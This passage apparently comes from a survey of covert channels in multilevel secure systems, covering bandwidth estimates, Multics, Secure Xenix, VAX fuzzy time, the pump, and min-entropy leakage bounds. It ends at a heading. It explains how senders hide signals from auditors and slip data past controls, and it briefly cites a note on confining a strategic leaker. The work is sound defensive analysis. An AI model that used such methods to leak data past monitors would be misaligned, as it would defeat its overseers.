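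Assuming that each exchange carries a single bit could also underestimate a channel's capacity. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, objected that channels based on counting do not fit a model with a few states. Where a system numbers its processes in sequence, a sender can start zero to seven of them, and the receiver can read three bits from the gap in the numbers. To send *n* bits this way, the sender may need to start up to 2ⁿ − 1 processes, but the switching and reading happen only once. If starting a process took 1 millisecond and the rest of the exchange took 20, sending one bit at a time would give 48 bits per second, and sending four at a time would give 114.

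Bits per second is also a poor measure of a transient channel, which transfers a fixed amount of data and then ceases to exist. The center advised analysts to consider transient channels only if that amount was large.

### Several channels at once

The estimates also left out what a spy could gain by combining channels, which the Orange Book did not ask developers to consider. A sender can set several variables before the receiver runs, so that two switches between programs are enough to send many bits. If this reduced the inode channel's share of the switching time to almost nothing, Tsai and Gligor's formula would give it a capacity of 66 bits per second instead of 47. On a machine with several processors, separate pairs of programs can also use different channels at the same time. As an approximation, the center suggested setting the switching time to zero and adding the capacities of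 channels that run in parallel.

Adding the capacities of individual channels can give too high a figure when the channels depend on each other. In Shieh's example, the Unix call that creates a file checks three channel variables in turn and stops at the first problem, so the receiver sees either success or one of three errors. These four possible outcomes provide two bits per call, whereas adding one bit for each variable would give three. For *N* variables checked in sequence, the capacity is log₂(N + 1) bits per call.

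Channels used in parallel can carry more than the sum of their separate capacities. Browne (1994) gave an example in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, though Shieh later thought it clear that this could never happen. Browne's imaginary system has two secret inputs and three public outputs, all either 0 or 1. Any one or two of the outputs look like fair coin tosses whatever the secret inputs are, so every channel that uses only one or two outputs has a capacity of zero. All three together reveal something about the inputs, because the number of 1s among them is odd 28 per cent of the time for one pair of secret input values and 88 per cent of the time for another.

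Browne called a list of channels complete if the channels on it, used together, account for all the information that leaks from the system. A complete list need not include every channel, and calculating the combined flow remains a separate problem. In his example, two analysts study his system and find only channels of zero capacity. The much shorter list is complete. The longer one includes more complicated channels, but none that uses the second output, so no calculation from that list could reveal the leak.

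## Attempts to bring real systems under the limits

Once developers had listed the channels and estimated the rate of each, they had to deal with the fast ones. They could stop security levels from sharing a resource, make the resource less predictable, slow it down, or record how programs used it. No method worked on every kind of channel, and channels through the hardware were the hardest to remedy.

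### Partitioning and random identifiers

Giving each security level a fixed portion of a shared resource removes the channel through it, because a high-level program can't use up anything available to a lower level. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin for Multics developers, gives the example of disk space. If each process has a limit, and the limits add up to no more than the disk's capacity, no process can detect that another has filled its share.

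Partitioning resources between security levels leaves some capacity idle. A level that has run out of memory can't use another level's spare memory, and the National Computer Security Center warned that this could slow a system significantly. Some partitions hardly affect speed, though. For example, Unix programs communicate through named objects such as message queues, and a system can keep a separate set of names for each level.

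A bus, the shared connection between processors and memory, cannot be divided this way, but security levels can take turns using it. The center described a scheduler for multiprocessor machines whose secure mode runs programs from only one level at a time. If four programs at four different levels are waiting for four processors, three of the processors sit idle. The center suggested letting administrators switch the mode on and off.

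Assigning process numbers at random added much less overhead, almost none. But it works alone only if there are enough numbers. If the range is too small, the system also has to delay the calls that read the numbers, and programs make those calls during normal work.

Loepere applied the same idea to disk space. If a system hands out disk blocks in order, a low-level program can request two blocks and see whether a high-level program took one in between. Allocating blocks at random makes the channel noisier. He also suggested making the answers to system status queries less precise, where nothing important depends on them, so that each answer carries fewer bits.

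### Delays and decoy processes

Delaying an error such as "table full" slowed a channel with little effect on legitimate users, but it was hard to put the delay in the right place. In Unix, five system calls could reach one flag in a file's inode by nine routes through the code. The center recommended delaying the few low-level functions that all the routes shared. But the delay then had to be long enough for the fastest route, so slower calls waited longer than necessary.

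Delaying each system call separately would avoid this, but the outer layers of the code could not always identify which channel a program was using. For example, the call that creates a file returned the same error whether the open-file table or the inode table was full. The right delay also differed between machines.

Another approach was to run decoy processes between the sender and the receiver that changed the channel's variable at random. Even if decoys cut the bandwidth by the full 75 per cent or so that Tsai and Gligor had calculated, the inode table in Secure Xenix would still leak about 12 bits per second, far above the guideline's limit of 1. The decoys also took processor time from other users.

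### Why audit often failed

Auditing a covert channel leaves it open and relies on spies' fear of getting caught. For this to work, the log has to identify the sender and the receiver, catch every real use of the channel and raise no false alarms about innocent programs.

Loepere compared a channel that uses requests for disk space with one that uses page faults. Programs seldom keep asking for space on a disk that they have just found full, so a run of such requests looks suspicious. But every program constantly causes page faults, which occur whenever it needs data that the system has to fetch from disk. Logging them all would produce a huge volume of records, and nothing in the records would distinguish a signal from ordinary work. The channel that Mullen demonstrated to Van Vleck on Multics used page faults.

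Storage channels were easier to log, but the records were still ambiguous. According to the National Computer Security Center, audit records at the time listed the process, the object, their classifications, the type of call and whether it succeeded, but not the variable that carried the signal. An auditor could often work out which variable a program had just read if a call failed because a table was full, but after a successful call, the program might have been reading the variable, changing it or doing something unrelated.

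A spy could use this ambiguity to hide a message. Suppose a call checks two tables in order and reports the first one that is full. The sender keeps the second table full and either fills the first or leaves room in it. The receiver gets an error about the first table if it is full and about the second if it isn't, so each call delivers one bit. But an auditor who examines the tables separately sees only an unbroken string of "full" results for each. The center considered such constant strings the only pattern an auditor could safely dismiss as noise.

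An auditor usually could not tell what had leaked, either. A Trojan horse can encrypt the data before sending them, so that the log entries look random. The auditor may be able to estimate how many bits got out, but not whether they contained a secret or were meaningless.

Shieh and Gligor proposed recording the channel variables as well and worked out solutions to these problems for Secure Xenix. Even so, at 0.1 bits per second, the guideline's threshold for audit, a 64-bit encryption key leaks in less than eleven minutes. The center thought a later check of the log might well miss such a short burst of activity.

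### Multics and Secure Xenix

To get a B2 rating, the developers of Multics had to search the system for storage channels. Loepere described their method as brainstorming. Several people who knew the system's internals sat in a room, proposed ways to misuse each mechanism and bluntly criticized each other's ideas. They then investigated the remaining ideas, estimated a rate for each channel and looked for a remedy.

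What they had to do next depended on the rate:

| Estimated rate | Acceptable responses on Multics |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Remove the channel or slow it |
| 10 to 100 bits per second | Remove it, slow it or audit its use |
| 1 to 10 bits per second | Any of these, or describe it in the security administrator's manual |
| Below 1 bit per second | Ignore it |

These rules were looser than the Orange Book's guideline. They allowed a channel of 9 bits per second to stay at full speed if the manual mentioned it, and one of 90 bits per second if the system audited it. Karger, Zurko and colleagues mention in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that Multics still received a B2 rating. Loepere's bulletin gives no rates for particular channels, so it does not show how well the remedies worked.

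The page-fault channel could remain because B2 did not cover timing channels. Van Vleck writes on the Multicians website that he and Mullen never calculated the channel's capacity.

The National Computer Security Center published rates for two channels in Secure Xenix. One uses the inode table. The other uses an upgraded directory, which has a higher classification than the directory that contains it. A program at the higher level either puts a file in the upgraded directory or leaves it empty. A program at the lower level then tries to remove the directory, which works only if it is empty. The center calculated this second channel's rate by two methods and got 0.51 and 0.57 bits per second.

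The times behind these figures suggest that the developers had already slowed the channel. Removing an empty directory took 180 milliseconds, but a failed attempt took 3,020. Failed calls are normally quicker than successful ones, so the system was probably delaying the error by about three seconds, although the center did not say so. If the failed call had taken only 20 milliseconds, Tsai and Gligor's formula would give 4 bits per second. A delay that legitimate users would rarely notice may therefore have been enough to bring this channel under the limit.

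### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation tried to reach the highest rating, A1, on its widely used VAX computers. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each ran an ordinary operating system at a single security level, and the kernel controlled what passed between the virtual machines.

Karger and colleagues described the kernel in 1990, when it was in the design analysis phase of its evaluation. They wanted it to perform acceptably, support existing software and run on commercial hardware with changes only to the processor's microcode, its lowest layer of instructions. It already ran well enough for its developers to work on it, and on a typical day about forty engineers and managers used it for editing, compiling and document formatting.

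An A1 rating required the developers to deal with timing channels, and the fastest of these were in the hardware. On VAX machines with several processors, the processors shared one bus to memory. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains how a Trojan horse could exploit this. During each millisecond, the Trojan horse either floods the bus with requests, to send a 1, or makes none, to send a 0. The receiver makes requests continuously and counts how many get through, reading a low count as 1 and a normal count as 0. The channel carries 1,000 bits per second, ten times the rate that the Orange Book called high.

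Access controls can't stop two programs from signaling through the timing of their bus use, because neither program touches the other's data. Auditing would have to record individual uses of the bus. The developers also wanted to use standard hardware, so they could not redesign the bus. Hu (1992) instead targeted the accurate clock that the receiver needs in every timing channel. His method, fuzzy time, adds noise to all the clocks available to a program.

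A program can measure time without the system clock by watching for events that happen at a predictable pace, such as a disk finishing a transfer or data arriving from a device, so blurring the clock alone would not have been enough. The kernel therefore held back all such events and delivered them together on the next tick of a random clock. For incoming events, these ticks came 20 milliseconds apart on average. The kernel also updated the time of day only on a tick and rounded it to the nearest tenth of a second. Outgoing requests waited for a separate set of random ticks.

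Fuzzy time slowed the bus channel by limiting the receiver to about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. The sender could put more information into each reading by using several levels of traffic instead of two, but this helps only a little, since doubling the number of levels adds just one bit per reading. Each processor also had its own random clock, so the sender did not know when the receiver's next reading would begin or end.

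Hu reported that the channel's rate fell from more than 1,000 bits per second to less than 10. The developers found that fuzzy time took up 5 to 6 per cent of processor time on tests with several programs running at once. Lipner had expected virtual time, from which fuzzy time developed, to slow systems unreasonably, but by this measure the slowdown from fuzzy time was acceptable.

### What fuzzy time left open

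The figure of less than 10 bits per second was weaker evidence than it appeared. Gray learned from Hu and his colleague John Wray that the team had written a sending program and a receiving program, run them on the real system and measured their speed. A working attack shows that a channel can carry at least that much, but a better attack might carry more. In Gray's words, the designers "simply have to hope" that spies would be no cleverer than they were.

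An upper bound would require calculating the channel's capacity, which Hu and Gray both found intractable. The effect of each input depends on when the receiver's last tick came, so an analyst has to consider whole sequences of inputs. If the sender makes one binary choice every millisecond, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in a tenth of a second, and the analyst would have to find the best way of distributing messages over all of them.

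Trostle (1993) analysed a simpler mathematical model of an operating system with fuzzy time. When ticks for incoming events came every 20 milliseconds on average, as in the VAX kernel, the model predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or one bit per tick. He proposed countermeasures, including a redesign of the scheduler, that would close or reduce the channels he studied. Although the prediction came from a model rather than a test of the kernel, it shows why one slow attack on the bus could not establish how much the whole system might leak.

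The 5 to 6 per cent slowdown measured only how much work the system got through, not how long a user waited for a reply. Gray expected the wait to matter for databases and other programs with a lot of input and output, because each request and each response had to wait for a tick. Programs that control equipment in real time might not be able to run at all without an accurate clock.

Fuzzy time also restricted what high-level programs could do with low-level data. If a high-level sender could quickly read memory that a low-level receiver was writing to, the receiver could tell the sender about each of its clock ticks, and the two could synchronize again. The developers therefore planned to blur the timing of those reads too. The random clocks also used more than 1,400 random bits per second, and to produce that many, the designers settled for a lower-quality generator. This gave spies another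 target, because anyone who could predict the ticks could undo much of the protection.

As an alternative, Gray proposed *probabilistic partitioning*, whose effect he could calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, the hardware chooses at random between two ways of running the bus. In the open mode, processors compete for the bus as usual. In the secure mode, each processor has a fixed turn, whether or not it needs one, and no covert signal gets through. Programs can still keep an accurate clock.

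Gray's model gave a capacity of just under 700 bits per second when the bus was always in the open mode, and capacity was almost proportional to the share of time spent in that mode. To reach 1 bit per second, the bus could be open for only about 0.15 per cent of the time. For the rest of the time, a processor on a four-processor machine could never use more than a quarter of the bus, even if the other three were idle. Meeting the guideline would therefore reduce performance almost as much as closing the channel completely. The method also needed special hardware and worked on only this channel, whereas fuzzy time was software and slowed every timing channel in the system.

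Digital cancelled the project before the A1 evaluation was finished. Gray mentions the cancellation in a footnote but gives no reason. In 1990, Karger and colleagues had stressed that the kernel was a research effort, with no commitment to sell it. They described the market for A1 systems as limited, and had rejected an earlier design partly because it would have cost too much for that market and would probably have faced export controls. These remarks make weak demand a plausible explanation but do not establish it. Nothing in either paper suggests that covert channels or the drawbacks of fuzzy time ended the project.

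The documented rates suggest that some kinds of channel were easier to limit than others. Random numbering could make the process-number channel negligible, and Secure Xenix's directory channel was below 1 bit per second, both with little burden on ordinary users. Fuzzy time probably removed most of the capacity of the VAX bus channel, but a rate near 10 bits per second would still have been ten times the guideline's limit.

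### The pump

Some covert channels arise from functions that users need, even when the security levels share no scarce resource. Moskowitz and Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory gave the example of a payroll system in which hours worked are low-level data and pay is high-level. Each week, a low-level program signals the high-level pay program to read the hours, then resets them to zero.

The low-level program must not reset the hours until the pay program has finished, so it waits for the pay program's acknowledgement. But a Trojan horse in the pay program can vary how long the acknowledgement takes, which creates a timing channel from the high level to the low level.

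Earlier researchers had proposed a version with no covert channel. A filter blocks the real acknowledgement and immediately sends an empty reply. The system keeps old versions of the hours so that the pay program has time to read the right figures. But it can't keep them forever, and it must not receive any signal of when the pay program has read them. If the request gets lost or the pay program is slow, the system may delete the hours before anyone has been paid for them, and the low-level program will receive no sign of the failure.

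The pump was Kang and Moskowitz's compromise. It sits between the two levels. The low-level program sends a message to the pump, which stores it, acknowledges it and passes it on to the high-level program. The pump deletes its copy only after the high-level program has acknowledged receipt, so messages don't get lost.

The low-level program receives only the pump's acknowledgements, which the pump delays by a random amount. The length of the delay depends on a moving average of the high-level program's response times. This tends to keep the low-level program from sending messages faster than the high-level program can accept them, which would eventually fill the pump's storage. When both programs work at about the same speed, the pump does not reduce performance.

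A Trojan horse in the high-level program can still change the average by responding slowly for a while, and the low-level program can eventually detect the change. Moskowitz and Kang therefore called the pump "quasi-secure". But each response changes the average only slightly, and the random delays further hide the change. They said this made even a very short message difficult to send quickly.

### The price of noise in a database

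Adding noise doesn't always work so well. Moskowitz and Kang studied a database that keeps copies of low-level data at higher levels. When a low-level user wants to change an item, all the higher-level users with copies vote on the change. The database commits it only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, the low-level user has to try again. A trusted program counts the votes and announces only the result.

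A Trojan horse at a high level can send data through its vote. It aborts to send a 1 and agrees to send a 0. A 1 always arrives, because a single vote is enough to abort. A 0 arrives only if all the other users agree too. Let *n* be the number of other users and *p* the chance that each of them aborts. The chance that a 0 arrives intact is then

s = (1 − p)ⁿ

This has the same form as the noisy processor channel, where only 0s could change, except that every vote takes one unit of time, or tick. The capacity in bits per tick is

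C = log₂(1 + s(1 − s)^((1 − s)/s))

The database could make the channel noisier by deliberately raising *p*. But this also affects honest users. When no Trojan horse is present, all *n* + 2 users, including the one requesting the change, abort with probability *p*. The average number of ticks before a change goes through is

E = 1/(1 − p)ⁿ⁺²

Moskowitz and Kang plotted both quantities for 13 other users. Their formulas give these values:

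| Chance that each user aborts | Chance that a 0 arrives intact | Capacity (bits per tick) | Average wait for a commit (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 0.0097 | 0.0052 | 211 |

With *p* at 0.1, the channel loses about 85 per cent of its capacity, but honest users wait almost five times as long. The noise slows down the spy and the honest user by similar factors. The number of bits a spy could leak in the time an honest user needs for one change, which is the capacity multiplied by the average wait, stays between about 0.7 and 1.1 in every row.

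The trade-off becomes severe if the database has to meet the Orange Book's limit. If a tick lasts 10 milliseconds, the channel starts at 100 bits per second. Reducing that to 1 bit per second would require *p* to be about 0.26, and the average commit would then take about a second instead of a hundredth of a second. This would slow every user because the signal is an ordinary part of every transaction, whereas a delay on a rare error slows mainly the spy.

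### The argument over systems with no covert channels

Proctor and Neumann thought developers were solving the wrong problem. They wrote that delays and noise merely keep spies from getting answers as quickly as legitimate users do. They wanted systems with no covert channels, which meant sharing resources differently and losing some efficiency.

Proctor and Neumann traced most covert channels to *dynamic allocation*, in which a system gives resources to whichever level needs them at the moment. This is efficient, but it lets lower levels detect how busy the higher ones are. *Static allocation* instead gives each level a fixed share and wastes whatever that level doesn't use. Proctor and Neumann also described two strategies that fall between static and dynamic allocation.

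With *delayed allocation*, a higher level may borrow resources that lower levels are not using, but a lower level can always take them back. The system must take equally long to hand over a resource whether it was idle or on loan, so that the lower level can't tell the difference. For processor time, the lowest level with work to do always goes first. High-level programs may wait indefinitely unless each level is guaranteed some time, but that guarantee makes the system less efficient.

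With *manual allocation*, the system changes the shares only in response to people, not programs. For example, it might divide processor time according to how many users are logged in at each level. A Trojan horse can't influence this count if users log in through a trusted path, a connection that no untrusted program can imitate. However, the count is a cruder estimate of demand than a direct measurement.

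Even with these strategies, Proctor and Neumann did not think a general-purpose processor could serve several security levels both securely and practically, so they gave each processor a single level. They wanted researchers to focus on securing the simpler devices that the levels would share, such as disk drives and network connections. This design would need more processors, but it would avoid the hard problem of hiding one program's activity from another on the same machine.

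Two years later, Moskowitz and Kang argued the opposite, that practical high-assurance systems could never be entirely free of covert channels. They said a multilevel system has to move information from low to high, or it is just two separate systems. To do this reliably, the sender needs confirmation that its messages have arrived, and any accurate confirmation depends on what is happening at the higher level. They also cited a proof by Mathur and Keefe that some database transactions across levels cannot be both secure and atomic (either every step takes effect or none does).

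Putting each level on its own processor does not remove this difficulty, because the high-level processor still has to send an acknowledgement to the low-level one. Proctor and Neumann recognised this. They suggested reserving enough space at the higher level for every message that might arrive, so that the sender would need no reply, but conceded that this could waste a great deal of capacity. They wrote that a practical multilevel system "apparently cannot provide reliable writing up without covert channels".

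The two sides therefore disagreed more about what users could give up than about what was possible. Proctor and Neumann's design could remove the channels that come from sharing a processor, including fast ones like the VAX bus channel. A site that also needed confirmed deliveries from low to high, or consistent records across levels, would still have to either accept some leakage or reserve resources it might never use.

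## Why a low rate can still give away a short secret

A site deciding how much leakage to accept needs more than a limit in bits per second, because a rate that is harmless for a large body of data can give away a short secret. The National Computer Security Center illustrated this in 1993 with one case about satellite images and another about encryption keys.

### Satellite images and session keys

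The images show crops in various countries. Each has 512 × 512 8-bit pixels, or about 2.1 million bits, and a collection may contain 10,000 images. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Orange Book called high, would leak one image in about 200 seconds. In an hour, a spy would get up to 18 images, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and an auditor would be very likely to notice a channel that ran for so long. The center considered this threat negligible and thought such a site could ignore channels of that speed.

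The keys are 64 bits long, and each lasts about as long as a login session, which the center took to be eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in 10 minutes 40 seconds and leave the spy most of the session to use it. The center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead. At that rate the whole key takes almost nine hours to leak, by which time it has expired.

Both calculations assume that the spy needs everything. Eighteen images are a tiny share of the collection, but a spy who wants one particular image can get it in three and a half minutes. If the Trojan horse can analyse the image and report only whether a harvest has failed, a ten-thousandth of a second is enough. The center did recognise that some facts about the images mattered more than the images themselves, such as their source, which might have a higher classification. The center suggested that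 trusted software process that information separately.

A spy also doesn't need the whole key. After four hours at 0.002 bits per second, about 29 of the 64 bits have leaked, leaving roughly 39 billion possible keys. A computer that can test a billion keys per second could try them all in 40 seconds. The key's expiry doesn't protect encrypted messages the spy has already recorded.

### A channel with zero capacity

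A stricter limit would not remove the problem, because a channel can deliver a short message perfectly and still have a capacity of zero. Moskowitz and Kang gave an example in 1994. Their imaginary channel carries one bit per use, without errors, but each use takes twice as long as the one before: 1 tick, then 2, then 4, and so on. Sending *n* bits therefore takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks

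The average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, which falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Capacity is the limit of this rate for very long messages, so it is exactly zero. Yet the channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks. With ticks of 10 milliseconds, it would perform like this:

| Length of message | Ticks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 bits | 15 | 0.15 seconds |
| 10 bits | 1,023 | 10 seconds |
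| 20 bits | 1,048,575 | 2.9 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 billion years |

For a 64-bit key, the capacity of zero gives the right impression. For the answer to a yes-or-no question, it is worthless.

The key would not be safe in Moskowitz and Kang's other example either, where a channel transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that. This channel's capacity is also zero, because the first tick does not affect the average over an endless transmission. An analyst could easily overlook it by following the National Computer Security Center's advice to consider transient channels only if they transfer a large amount of data.

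Capacity can also make a channel look faster than it is. It means only that some code exists with which a sender can approach the stated rate reliably. Moskowitz and Kang pointed out that this code may be very long and complicated, and such a code may be useless to a spy who has only ten bits to send.

### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang proposed judging a channel by a *small message criterion* as well as by its capacity. The criterion states what leak a site will tolerate, in terms of the message's length (*n* bits), the time it takes to get out (*τ*) and its accuracy (*ρ* per cent). Accuracy matters because a message may become harmless once it is garbled enough. Time matters because a site may accept a ten-bit leak that takes a week but not one that takes a second.

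A site could change the criterion as its data became more or less sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang wanted designers to distinguish high secrets from very high or critical ones, so that only the latter would get the strictest protection, which reduces performance. But they gave no values for the criterion's three parts and did not apply it to their example of the database whose users vote on each change.

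Their formulas can be used to calculate how long a one-bit secret takes to leak. Each time the spy requests a change, the Trojan horse votes to abort if the secret is 1 and to agree if it is 0, so a single successful change proves that the secret is 0. When noise reduces the capacity to 1 bit per second, about 1.9 per cent of requests succeed if the secret is 0. The spy then has a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one success in about 240 attempts, which take 2.4 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. If none succeeds, the spy can conclude that the secret is 1.

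The channel is therefore at the Orange Book's limit for most environments, but it would fail any small message criterion that forbade leaking one bit within a minute at 99 per cent accuracy.

### Fixed and continuing leaks

Whether the rate of a leak or the total amount leaked matters more depends on what the system protects. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) divides secure systems into two types. A *continuous-source* system fails only if information keeps leaking fast enough, while a *fixed-source* system fails once a small, fixed amount has leaked.

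Carrara (2016) explained in *Air-Gap Covert Channels* that a continuous-source system produces sensitive information faster than a slow channel can leak it. By the time a spy has collected enough, the information no longer matters. His examples include governments that declassify documents and companies that file for patents, since both eventually make their secrets public anyway. Capacity is a sensible measure for these systems. A fixed-source system depends on a short secret, such as an encryption key or a private signing key, and Carrara recommended the small message criterion for it.

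The distinction applies to secrets more than to systems, since one computer can hold both kinds. The satellite system had a large collection of images and also the identity of their source. A fixed secret can become like a continuing one if its owner keeps replacing it. The center's limit of 0.002 bits per second makes sense for session keys because a new key replaces the old one every eight hours and the spy has to start again. The same channel would leak a permanent 2,048-bit key in about twelve days.

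For fixed secrets, Carrara preferred auditing to slowing the channel. He measured the effect of auditing by *steganographic capacity*, the most data a sender can pass before the chance of detection reaches a chosen threshold. In several mathematical models, this amount grows only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. A sender who wants to leak ten times as much without a greater risk of detection must spread it over a hundred times as many uses. Carrara took this as evidence that good detection could limit the total leak to a fixed amount.

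The square root grows slowly, but it has no upper limit. If a sender could safely pass √n bits in *n* uses, they could pass a 64-bit key in 4,096 uses. To cap the total, a system would also have to limit how often anyone could use the channel or how long the secret stayed valid.

Carrara's advice also conflicts with the center's doubts about auditing. The center expected spies to prefer noisy channels, which are harder to audit correctly. The two disagree because the square-root results assume an auditor who observes the channel and knows the statistics of innocent use, whereas the center's auditors had only ambiguous logs. Even a successful audit may come too late if the secret is something like an informant's name, which can't be replaced the way a stolen key can.

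### The chance of a correct guess

The small message criterion still measures leaks in bits, but two leaks of the same number of bits can do very different amounts of harm. Researchers in *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret input, have tried to measure the harm directly.

Their usual measure used to be mutual information, the same quantity that analysts used for noisy covert channels. It is zero exactly when a program satisfies noninterference, which is reassuring, but its other values can mislead. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith demonstrated this in 2009 with a pair of small programs, which Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces. Applied to a 64-bit key, with every key equally likely, they work like this:

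- The *multiples program* outputs the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs the number 1.
- The *nine-bit program* always outputs the last 9 bits of the key.

The multiples program leaks about 8.2 bits by mutual information and the nine-bit program leaks 9, so the nine-bit program looks slightly worse. But the multiples program gives away the entire key one time in eight, while the nine-bit program always leaves 2⁵⁵ possible keys, so a spy has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

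Smith instead started from the chance that an adversary guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before the program runs, the best guess is the most likely secret, so this chance, which he called the *vulnerability*, is

V = max p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of secret *x*. After the program runs, the adversary sees the output and picks the most likely secret given that output. Averaging over the outputs gives a new vulnerability V′. The *min-entropy leakage* is log₂(V′/V), the number of times the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

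When a program always gives the same output for the same secret and all secrets are equally likely, this leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. The nine-bit program has 2⁹ outputs and still leaks 9 bits. The multiples program has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks about 61 bits, which leaves 3 bits of uncertainty and a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret.

Smith acknowledged that a single guess is a crude test, though an adversary with *m* guesses succeeds with probability at most *m* times the vulnerability. He compared the multiples program with one that reveals all but the last 3 bits of the key. Both leak about 61 bits by his measure. With eight tries, however, an adversary always finds the key if the program hides only those 3 bits, but finds it only about one time in eight with the multiples program.

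### Gain functions

In 2012 Mário Alvim and colleagues generalised Smith's measure to describe many kinds of attack. They used a *gain function* g(w, x), which gives an adversary's gain from taking action *w* when the secret is *x*.

If the action is a single guess, the gain is 1 when the guess is correct and 0 otherwise, which gives Smith's measure again. If the adversary has eight tries, the action is a list of eight guesses, and the gain is 1 when the secret is on the list. A gain function can also give credit for a near miss, or assign more value to some secrets, such as an administrator's password, than to others.

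Before seeing any output, the adversary chooses the action with the highest expected gain:

V = max over w of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x)

After seeing an output *y*, the adversary can choose a different action for each output. The best expected gain is then

V′ = Σ_y max over w of Σₓ p(x) p(y|x) g(w, x)

where p(y|x) is the probability of output *y* when the secret is *x*. The ratio V′/V shows how much the output has helped.

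### The factor-of-k bound

A designer rarely knows what a spy is after, and so cannot choose the right gain function. But one bound holds for all of them, as long as no gain is negative. If the output has *k* possible values, then

V′ ≤ kV

In other words, one observation can multiply the adversary's best expected gain by at most *k*.

To prove this, suppose an adversary who never sees the output picks one of the *k* values at random and acts as if it had appeared. Whatever the real output is, the pick matches it with probability 1/k, and the adversary then does as well as someone who saw it. A wrong pick can't bring the gain below zero, so the expected gain is at least V′/k. Since V is the best that anyone can do without the output, V is at least V′/k, and so V′ is at most kV.

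The proof doesn't depend on how the sender encodes the message, so no code can exceed the bound. It also applies to an adversary with limited computing power, because picking a value at random takes almost no computation.

A leaked bit has two possible values, so it can at most double an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. Doubling raises that chance from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻⁶³ for a 64-bit key, which is still negligible, but from 50 per cent to certainty for a yes-or-no secret with even odds. The table gives the highest chance that a leak of each size allows, which a sender can reach by encoding the secret well.

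| Secret | No leak | 1 bit | 10 bits | 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit key | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁶³ | 2⁻⁵⁴ | 2⁻²⁴ (1 in 17 million) |
| Four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 10 | certain |
| One name out of 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | certain | certain |
| Yes or no | 1 in 2 | certain | certain | certain |

### Turning the bound into a budget

A designer can use the bound to calculate how many bits may leak in total for a given tolerable risk. Suppose a site will accept a one-in-a-million chance that a spy with one guess finds a 64-bit key. It can then allow 44 bits to leak over the key's lifetime, because 2⁴⁴ × 2⁻⁶⁴ is just under one in a million. If the spy can test a billion keys, the chance before any leak is already about 2⁻³⁴, so the site can allow only 14 bits.

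Such a budget limits the total number of bits leaked, whatever the rate. On a channel of 1 bit per second, the bound doubles every second and grows by a factor of 2⁶⁰ in a minute. At 0.002 bits per second, it doubles about every eight minutes. A slower channel gives the owner more time to replace the secret, but if the secret never changes, any steady rate eventually uses up the budget.

The count also has to include everything the adversary can observe. A yes-or-no answer that can arrive at any of ten distinguishable moments has 20 possible values. If the system sometimes gives no answer, that is a 21st value. Ten answers with 20 values each allow 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 43 bits. The designer therefore faces the old problem of finding every channel, because a strict limit on the words of an answer does not prevent a signal in its timing.

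Noise can lower the factor below *k*. To calculate the factor, the designer finds the highest probability that any secret gives each output, and adds up these probabilities. If a yes-or-no signal arrives wrong 40 per cent of the time, the factor is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so a spy's chance of guessing a yes-or-no secret with equally likely answers rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. This protection holds only while the sender can't repeat the signal.

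### Losses, rare outputs and large stakes

The condition that no gain is negative rules out some realistic attacks. Suppose a burglar has to choose between two wires, gains 1 by cutting the right one and loses 1 by cutting the wrong one, which sets off an alarm. Without any information, the expected gain is zero. With one bit, it is 1, and no multiple of zero equals 1. If the worst possible loss is *c*, adding *c* to every gain restores the condition, and the bound becomes

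V′ ≤ kV + (k − 1)c

For the burglar, this gives 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. So information can be worth far more than the simple factor suggests when fear of a damaging mistake would otherwise have deterred the attack.

The bound is also an average over outputs. Suppose a program answers "yes" if the key has one particular value and "no" otherwise. A "yes" raises the adversary's chance of a correct guess from 2⁻⁶⁴ to certainty, but it appears in only one of 2⁶⁴ cases, so on average the chance only doubles. In general, the probability of getting an output that multiplies the chance of a correct guess by a factor *F* is at most k/F.

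A designer who worries more about rare disasters may want to weight the outcomes differently. *A Generalization of Axiomatic Approach to Information Leakage* (2024) replaces the plain average with a Kolmogorov–Nagumo mean, which applies a function to each value, averages the results and applies the function's inverse. It uses this mean to interpret a family of other leakage measures in terms of an adversary's rewards. The simple form of the factor-of-k bound applies to the plain average.

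Even when the bound holds exactly, increasing the value of a guess by a small factor can matter a lot if the stakes are large. Suppose a spy would gain $10 million from one correct guess. If the secret is a 64-bit key, the guess is worth about half a trillionth of a dollar, and one leaked bit doubles that. If the secret is whether a merger will go ahead, and the odds are even, one leaked bit raises the value of the guess from $5 million to $10 million. Both leaks count equally toward a cap on the number of bits, but a sender able to work out which bits would do most harm, the kind that the 2026 note on strategic confinement considers, would leak the one about the merger.

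## Covert channels in clouds and processors after the Orange Book

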